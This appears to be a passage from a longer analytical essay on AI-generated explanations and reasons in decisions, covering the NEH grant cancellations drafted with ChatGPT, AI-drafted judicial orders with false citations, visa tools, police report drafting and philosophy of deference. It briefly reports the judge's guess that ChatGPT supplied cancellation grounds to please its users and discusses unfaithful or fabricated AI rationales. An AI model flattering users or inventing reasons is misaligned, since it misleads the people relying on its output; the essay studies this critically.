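Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations on more practical grounds. They accept that these explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that an approximation can still help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs. It can also make the doctor and the software together more accurate, as in the X-ray study. Combined with information about how developers built and tested the software, it can help the doctor justify relying on an output. They point out that human experts often give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgments, and that medicine relies on those explanations anyway.

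The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks, because people's accounts of their own decisions can be unreliable too. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations can increase automation bias, and that in some studies people performed worse with explanations than without them. The X-ray study shows that explanations can help an expert who can check them against the image, but not that they help an officer who has only a written rationale and a queue of applications.

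The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about his own job. Lack of money is still a good justification, but they concede that an insincere justification can't reliably guide action, since the manager would reject the proposal even if the money became available.

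### Repeating the explanation to the applicant

Both articles are mainly about an explanation that passes from the software to its reader. The bank's letter adds another step, because the officer reads "short time in current job" and the applicant then reads it as the reason for the decision.

The gain in accuracy that Hatherley and colleagues describe remains, because it comes before the letter. If the explanation helped the officer catch a wrong recommendation, the applicant benefits whatever the letter says. Their point about justification also holds if eight months really is a ground on which the bank refuses loans and the officer has confirmed the date. The applicant can then dispute the ground or the date, even if neither affected the software's output.

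Their argument about understanding does not apply to the applicant. A doctor who knows the marked regions are approximate and has seen how the software behaves with many patients can treat an explanation as a rough guide. The applicant sees one sentence without this background and will naturally read it as exact. He also can't try different inputs to see what happens.

Babic and Cohen's objection about guiding action becomes more serious. The applicant waits four months, until he has been in his job for a year, and applies to the first bank again. He still spends 45% of his income on debts, so the software recommends another refusal. The explanation now names his debts, and the second letter gives him a reason that also applied to his first application. If the first letter had included it, he could have spent those four months paying off his debts.

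Their charge of insincerity changes the most when it is applied to the officer instead of the software. LIME has no beliefs, so it can be insincere only in a loose sense, and a screen that labels its output "approximate explanation" need not mislead the officer. But when she tells an applicant "I declined your loan because you have been in your job for only eight months", she is expressing a belief about her own decision. If she never considered how long he had been in his job, the statement is false, and it is a pretext if she knows this. If she checked his start date and refused because of it, the statement is true, even though the software never used that information. Her reason is then sincere, but the applicant still has no faithful explanation of the software's recommendation.

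Babic and Cohen suggest that an honest clerk could say that nobody knows why the judge refused parole, but that the decision is defensible on several grounds, including the missing diploma. Similarly, the loan officer could write that the software recommended refusal for reasons she can't confirm, and that she checked how long the applicant has been in his job and thinks it is too short. The applicant would then know which part of the letter she can vouch for, and that staying in his job longer might not change the software's recommendation if he applies again.

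## Decisions whose written reasons an AI drafted

Some officials ask a language model to write the reasons for a decision and then put those reasons on file. The best-documented case comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums, archives and documentaries. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 NEH grant recipients received notices cancelling their awards, which were worth over $100 million in total. Two staffers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to write reasons for many of the cancellations.

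Scholarly associations and writers sued, and on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. By then their lawyers had the prompt, the spreadsheets and the emails, and had questioned the officials under oath.

### The prompt and the answers

In January 2025, the President ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated how closely each grant made under President Biden related to DEI. The DOGE staffers, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties and had no experience awarding grants or judging humanities projects. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those NEH staff had rated "N/A", and testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI.

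Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from an NEH spreadsheet. His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to a list of court exhibits published by ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs. The fuller version of the prompt in that list also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

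A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about twenty words, enough to name a theme but not to assess a project. Fox also did not define DEI in his prompt, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Because he asked whether a project related to DEI "at all", a very weak connection was enough for a "Yes".

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for connecting it with DEI |
|---|---|
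| A new pavilion at a whaling museum | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
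| Talks on Chinese American veterans | It recognises the veterans' contributions and experiences |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | A summary of the project, followed by "#DEI" |

The answer about plastics was almost 180 characters long and began "Yes. This description highlights". It broke the length limit and used a forbidden phrase, unless Fox added that instruction later.

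McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that the staffers wanted grounds for cancelling grants and supplied them to please the user. This is a guess, and ChatGPT sometimes answered "No", for instance about a programme for veterans and others in West Texas to read war literature. One way to test it would be to run the same descriptions through a neutrally worded prompt. Each explanation may also have left out whatever produced the "Yes", as any language model's rationale may.

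### What the officials read, and who sent the notices

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's description, its size and whether any money remained unpaid. They did not read the applications, the material NEH staff had produced in reviewing them, or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh considered the spreadsheet's description "thorough". Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written them.

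In an email to Fox on 1 April, McDonald wrote that a project should keep its funding wherever the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he also wrote, "it's your decision". Both staffers rejected his recommendation. He later testified that some of the rationales had seemed to him too weak to support a cancellation. Unlike the Cigna doctors, who had the authority to refuse the software's output but did not examine the cases, McDonald compared some of the reasons with the outcomes but could not change the outcomes.

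Fox then sent the notices from an email account outside the NEH. They ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", which McDonald said he had not typed, though he had allowed DOGE to use his name.

The notices did not include ChatGPT's explanations. The version that McMahon reproduces told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities, that the NEH was redirecting money to the President's agenda, and that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms. Nobody had checked whether individual recipients had broken those terms. If the people who drafted the notice knew this, the claim of noncompliance was a pretext. Grantees also could not answer the reason recorded in the spreadsheet. The foundation restoring the house in Albany could not object that Dutch settlers had nothing to do with DEI, because nobody had told it that DEI was the issue.

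### What they could say under oath

The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox in January 2026, about ten months after he prepared the lists. He could explain the cancellations they asked about. He agreed that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". He defended the label on a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, saying the film concerned Jewish culture and "marginalized female voices".

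Fox may have had these reasons in mind when he cancelled the grants, or he may have found them later in the documents the lawyers showed him, just as Wu's annotators found reasons to praise a response they had rejected. His testimony fits either explanation, and he left no note from the time showing that he had considered the two projects separately. The difference hardly mattered to the court, because by agreeing with ChatGPT's reasons, Fox confirmed that the government had treated the race, religion and sex of a project's subjects as grounds for ending its grant.

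McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain how DOGE had chosen which grants to keep. For example, he did not know why DOGE had kept a grant for 200 new entries in an encyclopedia of Virginia. He agreed that several of ChatGPT's rationales were inadequate, including one that connected the digitisation of antique flap books with inclusivity. He also said that a cancelled programme of Holocaust education was neither DEI nor wasteful.

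McMahon concluded that McDonald had not made the decisions and that his name on the notices was a "fig leaf". She took his inability to explain the decisions as evidence of this. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since people who did make a choice can also explain it badly. McDonald's email is much stronger evidence, because he wrote it before most of the notices went out and had no lawsuit to think about. Cavanaugh's testimony that he and Fox overruled McDonald supports it.

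### The argument that ChatGPT only supplied context

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to identify the "context" in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". On this account, the humans still made up their own minds, and any discrimination in ChatGPT's answers was not theirs.

McMahon found not "a scintilla of evidence" that either staffer had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense. Neither Fox nor the government could name a single grant that Fox had left alone after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. She also held that the government could not treat ChatGPT as a separate actor, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She pointed out that lawyers who file briefs with invented citations do not escape punishment by blaming the software.

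The finding is convincing because some of the answers were so bad. Had the tool been very accurate, a reviewer might have had no reason to disagree with it. Nobody planted the bad answers, but they served the same purpose as seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs used to test whether a reviewer is paying attention. Fox might defend a few by his own broad standard, since he testified that he counted a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender", which would include Dutch colonial culture. But that standard does not cover a museum of ornamental metalwork, or a medical humanities course that ChatGPT linked to DEI because it would improve students' well-being.

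It is less clear that ChatGPT's answers determined which grants DOGE cancelled. McMahon wrote that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because of the DEI label "and that basis alone". She also found that DOGE had targeted grants because they dated from the Biden administration, and McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, so about 420 were cancelled without the label. DOGE spared only about 40 Biden-era grants, so a "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant.

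By the counterfactual test, many of the grants labeled DEI would probably have ended even without the label. For those grants, ChatGPT's explanation would be a rationalization for a cancellation the staffers wanted anyway. The court did not have to separate the two motives because it held that both were unconstitutional.

### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment because they penalised grantees for viewpoints that officials associated with DEI, and for their perceived connection with the previous administration. The cancellations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because officials had chosen which grants to cancel by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. McMahon also ruled that Congress had given DOGE no authority to cancel NEH grants.

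The judge did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. American courts usually use that statute to examine whether an agency acted arbitrarily, and they apply the rule against reasons invented for litigation under it. The ruling therefore does not bar agencies from using AI to write their reasons or require them to review those reasons in a particular way. The judge's remarks about meaningful review responded to the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT. An agency head with proper authority and a lawful criterion could use the same method without breaking the rules that decided this case, though the decision might still fail under the Act.

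McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices but did not require it to pay out the grants immediately. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), a commentary dated 2 July, mentions no appeal. The government still had a few days left of the usual sixty to file one.

### How the prompt came to light

The use of ChatGPT might easily have remained secret, because none of the 27 documents that the government first gave the court as the complete record of the decision mentioned it. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and allowed the plaintiffs to seek more. About 3,700 more documents followed, and the depositions took place in January. The officials had lost some messages on Signal, an app that can delete conversations automatically, but the plaintiffs won without them.

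Ascher calls the exchange with ChatGPT a "smoking gun" of a kind that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Officials who sort grants by race in their heads seldom write down the question they are deciding, but Fox had to type his to get an answer. The exchange may therefore have left better evidence of his criterion than an unaided decision would have.

Better-written reasons would have weakened that evidence. If Fox had asked for a 120-character statement of how each project departed from the agency's funding priorities, and had deleted any silly answers, the spreadsheet would have contained a thousand sensible-looking reasons, and McDonald would have had fewer grounds for objecting to them. The staffers would still not have read a single application, but the lawyers could have established that only by asking them, as they did, or by finding records of which files they had opened.

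### Judges who withdrew their orders

A judge's reasons get closer scrutiny because the losing side usually has a lawyer who will look up the cases cited. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and misreported how some of those cases had ended. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against DEI programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the suit and quoted words that were not in the law.

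Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Each said the document had gone out before his staff finished their usual checks.

These accounts explain how the errors got past the judges, but they don't show whether the judges ruled for the reasons given in the drafts. A judge may decide on the outcome, ask a clerk to write it up, and sign a draft whose false citations never influenced him. Or he may read the draft before forming a view and be persuaded by it, perhaps partly by a false quotation. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, which leaves open whether he already had good independent grounds or kept the outcome and found better reasons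 for it.

Judges borrowed text long before language models existed. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a medical negligence judgment in which the trial judge had copied 321 of 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. The court disapproved of the practice but held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The defendants had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. The judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, which suggested that he had considered the issues.

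Under that test, disagreement with the source is valuable evidence. The plaintiffs' submissions were on the court file, so anyone could compare them with the trial judge's judgment. But if a judge adopts an AI draft and chambers delete it, nobody can tell whether the judge rejected half of it or only corrected the spelling.

### An award set aside and a disclosure

A Quebec court was stricter with a labour arbitrator in 2026. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that the Superior Court set aside the arbitrator's award because he or she had unlawfully delegated the writing of the reasons to AI. According to Blake, case law already barred decision-makers from delegating that task to a party, a lawyer or tribunal staff, and the court added AI to the list. The court suggested that AI might be acceptable for insignificant parts of the reasons, but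 left that question for later cases.

The court had to infer the arbitrator's use of AI from the reasons, important parts of which relied on nonexistent legal authorities that the court called "delusional". An arbitrator whose AI cited only real cases would have broken the rule just as badly, but the losing party would have had no obvious reason to suspect it, and the decision would probably have stood.

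The court also worried that AI could destroy the secrecy of a judge's deliberations because, according to Blake, all uses feed back into the program for others. Whether that happens depends on the product. The English judiciary gives its members a version of Microsoft's Copilot that, according to the judiciary's guidance, keeps their inputs private. Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, used it in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute over which documents the tax authority had to disclose, and said so in his decision.

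McNall explained that he had used Copilot to summarise documents, treated its summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. He thought the case suitable because he was deciding a limited procedural question on paper and did not have to assess any witness's honesty. He wrote that the decision carried his name and that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself.

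Readers have to take McNall's word for that last statement, because it is about his own reasoning. But his description of the task makes it more credible. The parties know what they argued, so they can check whether he understood them, and they know which part of the work to examine for the AI's influence. The main danger is omission. If a summary leaves out the taxpayer's best argument but describes the others accurately, a judge who checks each sentence against the documents will find nothing wrong. He will notice the omission only if he also searches the documents for arguments missing from the summary.

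No error exposed McNall's use of AI, so the parties would probably never have known about it without his disclosure. Lawyers found the withdrawn orders and the Quebec award because they contained mistakes. A count of such cases leaves out every accurate draft, including those that the adjudicator never read, so these cases are little evidence of how often adjudicators use AI to write reasons or how bad the results usually are.

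### Visa refusals from a menu of reasons

Most visa officers have little time to write reasons for a refusal, and few applicants have a lawyer who will check those reasons. In 2018, Canada's immigration department developed a software tool called Chinook to help officers process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. It copies information from the department's main case system into a spreadsheet, so officers can view many applications together. It also offers standard refusal sentences that officers can select and edit.

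The department says that Chinook contains no AI and does not make decisions. This section includes it because the officer is in a similar position to someone approving an AI draft. She sees only part of the file, and the text explaining her decision exists before she has looked at the applicant.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly over the use of Chinook. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, although the department had described the tool differently, but he upheld the refusal. He held that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to judge whether it was fair and reasonable, regardless of any use of AI, because doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

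This approach is defensible as far as the applicant's legal rights are concerned. If the file supports the refusal, sending the case back because of the software may only produce the same answer a year later. But the approach makes it hard for the court to detect when an officer hasn't read the file. For example, an officer might refuse a student by selecting a sentence about insufficient funds. If the file contains a bank statement showing ample savings and the officer hasn't mentioned it, the court may well set the refusal aside, as it has in many cases where officers used standard wording that didn't address the evidence. If the student really is short of money, the sentence fits equally well whether the officer studied the accounts or just chose the most common option.

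The working spreadsheet might help tell these officers apart, but the department does not keep it. In an affidavit for an earlier case, the immigration official Andie Daponte explained that the department keeps only what officers transfer to the main case system. An applicant can therefore obtain an officer's notes but not the spreadsheet used to produce them. The NEH plaintiffs would have faced the same difficulty if Fox had saved only his final list.

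### Police reports drafted from audio

A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report has an advantage over the visa officer because she was present at the events it describes. Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon launched in 2024, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report. It leaves gaps for the officer to fill in, and she then edits the text and confirms that it is accurate.

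An officer reviewing an AI-drafted police report can use her memory of the event to catch errors that no outsider could. Some errors are obvious, as when a draft produced during a software trial in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Others are easier to miss. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept AI-assisted reports, and described an otherwise excellent one that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who signed that report would be vouching for something false, perhaps under penalty of perjury.

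An accurate draft can still give the wrong reasons for an officer's actions. A police report explains why the officer stopped, searched or arrested someone, and audio is a poor guide to those reasons. Suppose an officer searches a car because she saw the driver push something under the seat, but she doesn't mention it aloud. The recording contains the driver's hesitant and contradictory answers, so the draft presents those as the grounds for suspicion. The officer reads it an hour later, finds every sentence true, and signs. The report now gives a justifying reason instead of the one that motivated her search.

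She might notice the omission and add the movement under the seat. But reading the draft can change the memory she would check it against. Elizabeth Loftus and other psychologists have shown since the 1970s that information people receive after an event can change what they remember of it. An officer who reads a coherent account before writing her own may sincerely come to remember that the answers made her suspicious. When a defence lawyer later questions her about the search, she may be confabulating from a document she signed.

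Body-camera footage can show that an AI-drafted report was based on too little information. In a November 2025 ruling on federal agents' use of force during immigration operations in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis described footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a brief sentence and some images. She wrote that this practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the footage. As in the NEH case, the record included the request as well as the result, whereas only the report would have remained if the agent had made the request with the camera off.

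The AI's drafts were often unavailable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep its original text once the officer had finished with it. An Axon product manager had said this was by design, to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". A defence lawyer reading the signed report could not find out which sentences the officer had written, changed or left alone.

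SB 524, a California law in force since January 2026, requires police departments to keep that evidence by retaining the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the software and which footage the draft came from. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed it and that the facts are true. The law does not treat the draft as the officer's statement.

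A lawyer can now compare the two texts. If the officer replaced "gave inconsistent answers" with a description of the movement under the seat, she evidently had a reason in mind that the software had not supplied. If the texts are identical, she may have checked the draft and found nothing to correct, or she may have signed it unread. A statement that the footage contradicts would suggest she did not check it well. If the draft is accurate, the lawyer has to ask her why she searched the car, but by then she has read the report, which may influence her answer.

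## Whether a person who defers can have genuine reasons

A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report at least saw the driver, but a benefits officer who trusts the software may have seen only its recommendation. She could respond in several ways to the objection that any ground she gives for a refusal must be a sham. She could argue that trusting a reliable system is itself a reason, or that the £600 became her reason once she found it. She could also argue that officers without software invent their reasons too, or that the claimant needs good grounds rather than a history of her thinking.

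### Trusting the software as a reason

Suppose the officer says, "The software is reliable, and I saw no sign of an error." If both statements are true and she refused the claim because of them, she has reported her motivating reason accurately. It may also be a good reason. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if she would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by following its instructions than by weighing those reasons herself. The reasons that apply to the officer are the benefit rules and the claimant's income. If following the software leads her to the right result more often than reading the file would, she has the kind of reason Raz described for following it. Raz was mainly concerned with bodies that issue orders, and the software only makes recommendations, but he thought trust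 in experts worked in much the same way.

Raz also held that an authority's instruction replaces the reasons behind it rather than adding to them. Suppose the software recommended refusal because of the £600. An officer who counts the £600 as one ground and the recommendation as another counts the same reason twice. And if she relies on the recommendation instead of the facts in the file, she can't also claim to have weighed those facts.

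Seeing no sign of an error is weaker evidence that a recommendation is correct than it may seem. Raz pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. If someone adds thirty numbers and only one of them has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by less than one. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until somebody repeats the sum. Similarly, the officer can notice the wrong claimant's name on a recommendation and still defer on everything else. But to discover that the software wrongly counted a loan repayment as income, she would have to do the work that deferring was supposed to save her.

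Philosophers disagree about how much evidence a person needs before she believes what others tell her. David Hume thought that we trust witnesses because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe one another, and that children could hardly learn anything otherwise. Some modern philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, hold that a person may accept what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it. On that view, the officer might be entitled to accept what the software tells her if she sees no sign of error. But Reid's argument relied on people's natural truthfulness, which software does not have. Hume's standard, which suits her situation better, requires her to know something about the software's record.

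### What she has to know about reliability

A recommendation from software that is 95% accurate may not justify a refusal. Suppose an office receives 2,000 claims and should refuse 100 of them. The software is right about 95% of the claims that the office should refuse and 95% of those it should pay. It therefore recommends refusing 95 of the 100 bad claims and 95 of the 1,900 good ones, so half of its recommended refusals are wrong.

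If an officer signs all 190 refusals because the software is 95% accurate, her reason is true but does not support signing them. She needs to know how often the software's recommended refusals are right, preferably for claims like the one she is deciding. She doesn't have to measure this herself. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that an expert has the evidence for it. But somebody must have that evidence. If the officer trusts her manager, the manager trusts the vendor, and the vendor points to how often officers approve the recommendations, none of them has checked whether the refusals are right.

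Even a well-supported statement about reliability doesn't explain what was wrong with the claim, and the office could put the same sentence in every letter. A claimant who is told only that the software is usually right can't correct a mistake about the £600. The philosopher Alison Hills draws a related distinction between knowing that an act is wrong, which a person can do by taking moral advice on trust, and understanding why it is wrong. The officer may likewise know that a claim should fail without being able to explain why, or to say whether a slightly different claim would succeed.

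### When the officer disagrees with the recommendation

Deferring is easy when the officer has no opinion of her own. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that a reviewer who does have an opinion often needs to know the system's reasons before anyone can properly hold him responsible for the decision.

In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a hiring system that a trustworthy organisation has accredited. Because of a hidden bias, the system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, and Herbert follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination, because people are responsible for an action under a given description only if they are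 able to know that the description fits what they are doing. Similarly, a person who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through an unforeseeable fault is responsible for turning on the light, but not for the electrocution.

This leaves April with nobody to blame, like the victim of a natural disaster, even though people designed, bought and used the system that harmed her. An explanation could help, because if it showed that the system had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might notice that these were clues to her race.

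Now suppose Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three because of her grades at Yale, her experience abroad and her foreign language skills, but the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and without an explanation he cannot tell whether he or the system is mistaken, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that an unexplained recommendation is therefore pointless if the reviewer agrees with it and undermines his ability to make a responsible decision if he disagrees.

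Agreement is still useful if the reviewer formed his view independently, because it makes an error less likely and lets him spend his time on other cases. A choice between two conflicting views need not be arbitrary either, because the reviewer may know how often each party is right. Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that the two track records may be equally good, or that nobody may know how to measure success. The benefits example shows how detailed the track record would have to be. Suppose the officer, working alone, judges 85% of each kind of claim correctly, and her errors are independent of the software's.

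| Disagreement | Number of claims out of 2,000 | Software is right |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends refusal, officer would pay | 95 | about 14 (15%) |
| Software recommends payment, officer would refuse | 275 | about 271 (98%) |
| All disagreements | 370 | 285 (77%) |

When the software recommends refusal and the officer would pay, she is right 85% of the time, even though the software is more accurate overall and is right in 77% of all their disagreements. Most claims are good, so a recommended refusal is much more likely to be a mistake when a second, independent reader thinks the office should pay. If she had these figures, she could settle the disagreement sensibly without any explanation. But few offices are likely to have them, and her errors will not be independent of the software's if the same bank entry misleads both. Baum and colleagues therefore seem right about most workplaces,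 although other things besides an explanation could help.

They favour what they call reason explanations, which state the considerations that the system counted for or against an outcome and how much weight each had. An officer could use one to find out whether her disagreement with the software's decision is about a fact, such as whether the £600 arrived before or after the claim, or about what follows from the facts, such as whether a loan repayment counts as income.

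Simpler explanations can hide this difference. Baum and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Because of the bribe, the system gives April no credit for her degree and also counts the bribe against her character. Herbert, who is not very scrupulous, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he would not know whether the bribe had affected the assessment of her degree, her character or both. Similarly, the officer cannot tell from "without the £600, the software would have recommended payment" whether the software treated the money as income or as a sign that the claimant was hiding an account. The claimant would need different evidence to answer each.

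Baum and colleagues add that a reviewer who works through a disagreement in this way can later cite the reasons that he took to justify the decision when he made it, which an officer who merely defers cannot do. But the explanation has to be faithful, and Baum and colleagues want it to name the information that actually contributed to the recommendation. Yet they suggest building it the way LIME does, which can list a factor that the software never checked. The officer might then resolve a disagreement about the £600 when the software had confused the claimant with somebody else.

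### Making a later reason one's own

Suppose the officer approves the refusal, opens the file afterwards, finds the £600 and is convinced by it. Cushman's defence of rationalization seems to support her. In one of his examples, an infant crawls to a high place and instinctively pulls back from the edge. The infant had no belief about heights, but may come to believe that they are dangerous by treating the movement as if it had been reasoned. The new belief is true and will be useful elsewhere.

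Cushman calls this a "useful fiction", because the belief did not cause the movement. But the theory assumes that whatever did cause the action contained good information. Cushman thinks this is generally true of instincts, habits and social norms, since evolution, experience and culture have shaped them. But norms can be too broad. In Fiji, a taboo stops pregnant women from eating certain seafoods. Most of these are toxic, but some are harmless relatives of the toxic ones. A woman who concludes from the taboo that all of them are dangerous will be wrong about the harmless ones. An officer who learns what counts as suspicious by finding reasons for the software's refusals will pick up its errors in the same way. If she approved a refusal only to clear her queue, there may be nothing to learn from her approval.

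Psychologists also dispute how far rationalization changes what people think. *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* (Stafford, 2020) examines effect sizes in studies that Cushman cites. In one, researchers tricked people into believing they had subliminally chosen one of two holiday destinations, and people then rated that destination higher. The largest average change was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Two classic studies from the 1950s found larger shifts, of about 11% and 13% of the scale. Stafford accepts that rationalization exists and that laboratory methods may capture only a weak version of it. But if the effects are this small, the officer may write about the £600 without coming to care about it much.

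Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka accept that rationalization can be useful, but argue that it sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs about the world less accurate. For example, an officer who convinces herself that everyone she refuses is cheating might find her work easier to bear, which would benefit her but not the claimants. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that rationalization typically leaves people more confident than their evidence warrants, which would make the officer slower to reconsider.

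Lisa Bortolotti makes a more modest case for confabulated explanations, arguing that they help people see themselves as competent and coherent agents and keep them exchanging information about their choices. If the officer tells a colleague that she refused a claim because of the £600, the colleague can point out that the money looks like a birthday present. They have less to discuss if she says she doesn't know why. This benefit depends on somebody hearing the explanation while the decision can still change, and on the officer taking the reply seriously.

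If the officer finds the £600 only after refusing the claim, she cannot truthfully say "I refused the claim because of the £600". But she may be telling the truth if she says "I am upholding the refusal because of the £600", even if she first saw the bank statement a minute ago, because this describes her present position. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between what first led a person to a belief and what keeps her believing it. The distinction applies well to a refusal because the officer can usually withdraw it. If she checks the file before the letter goes out, and would cancel the refusal if she found nothing, then the £600 is a genuine reason for sending the letter.

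One way to test whether the officer has made a reason her own is to see what she does when it is disproved. Suppose the claimant proves that the £600 was a friend repaying a loan. If the officer reverses the refusal, she was maintaining it because of the income. If she searches the file again and writes that the claimant also replied late to a letter, the income was probably not why she was maintaining it. In a commentary on Cushman's article, Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe this switching of reasons as the main social harm of rationalization. When people give their real reasons, others can change their minds by showing that a reason is false or does not support the conclusion. A person who is rationalizing moves on to another reason, so the real one is never discussed.

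The test isn't conclusive, since a claim can fail on two independent grounds and an officer may honestly rely on both. The test would be fairer if she had to list all her grounds at the start. She could also admit in her letter that she approved the recommendation before she checked the bank statements.

### Comparison with officers who have no software

Officers who work without AI might not pass these tests either. Lawyers have long had the same doubt about judges. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he would study all the material in a case, brood over it and wait for a hunch about the right result. The reasoning in the published opinion came afterwards. Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges generally start from a tentative conclusion and work backwards to premises that support it. Both were legal realists, who studied what judges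 do as well as what they say they do.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make a similar point about AI. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument he opposes into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.

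A defender of the officer could extend this argument to sign-off. If unaided officers also decide first and find their reasons later, it seems unfair to criticise her for doing the same with software, especially if the software makes fewer mistakes than they do. Researchers whose work was reported in The Psychologist argue that we may harm social welfare if we demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only think we understand. The magazine agreed, but stressed that somebody has to show that the algorithm is more accurate.

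Both of Hill's premises are open to question. Evidence that people sometimes rationalize does not show that they usually do. In another commentary on Cushman's article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that reasoning is common and rationalization rare, because experiments that alter the reasons people give for a moral judgment also alter the judgment. They expect more rationalization in ambiguous cases where people struggle to decide, which are also the cases in which a claimant most needs a careful officer.

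As for the second premise, two decision-makers can be equally opaque without deserving equal treatment. An office can replace software or make it keep records in ways that it cannot with an officer's brain. A fault in the software can also affect every claim in the country, while one officer's prejudice affects only her own cases. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. If unaided officers do routinely invent their reasons, claimants have grounds to demand better from them too.

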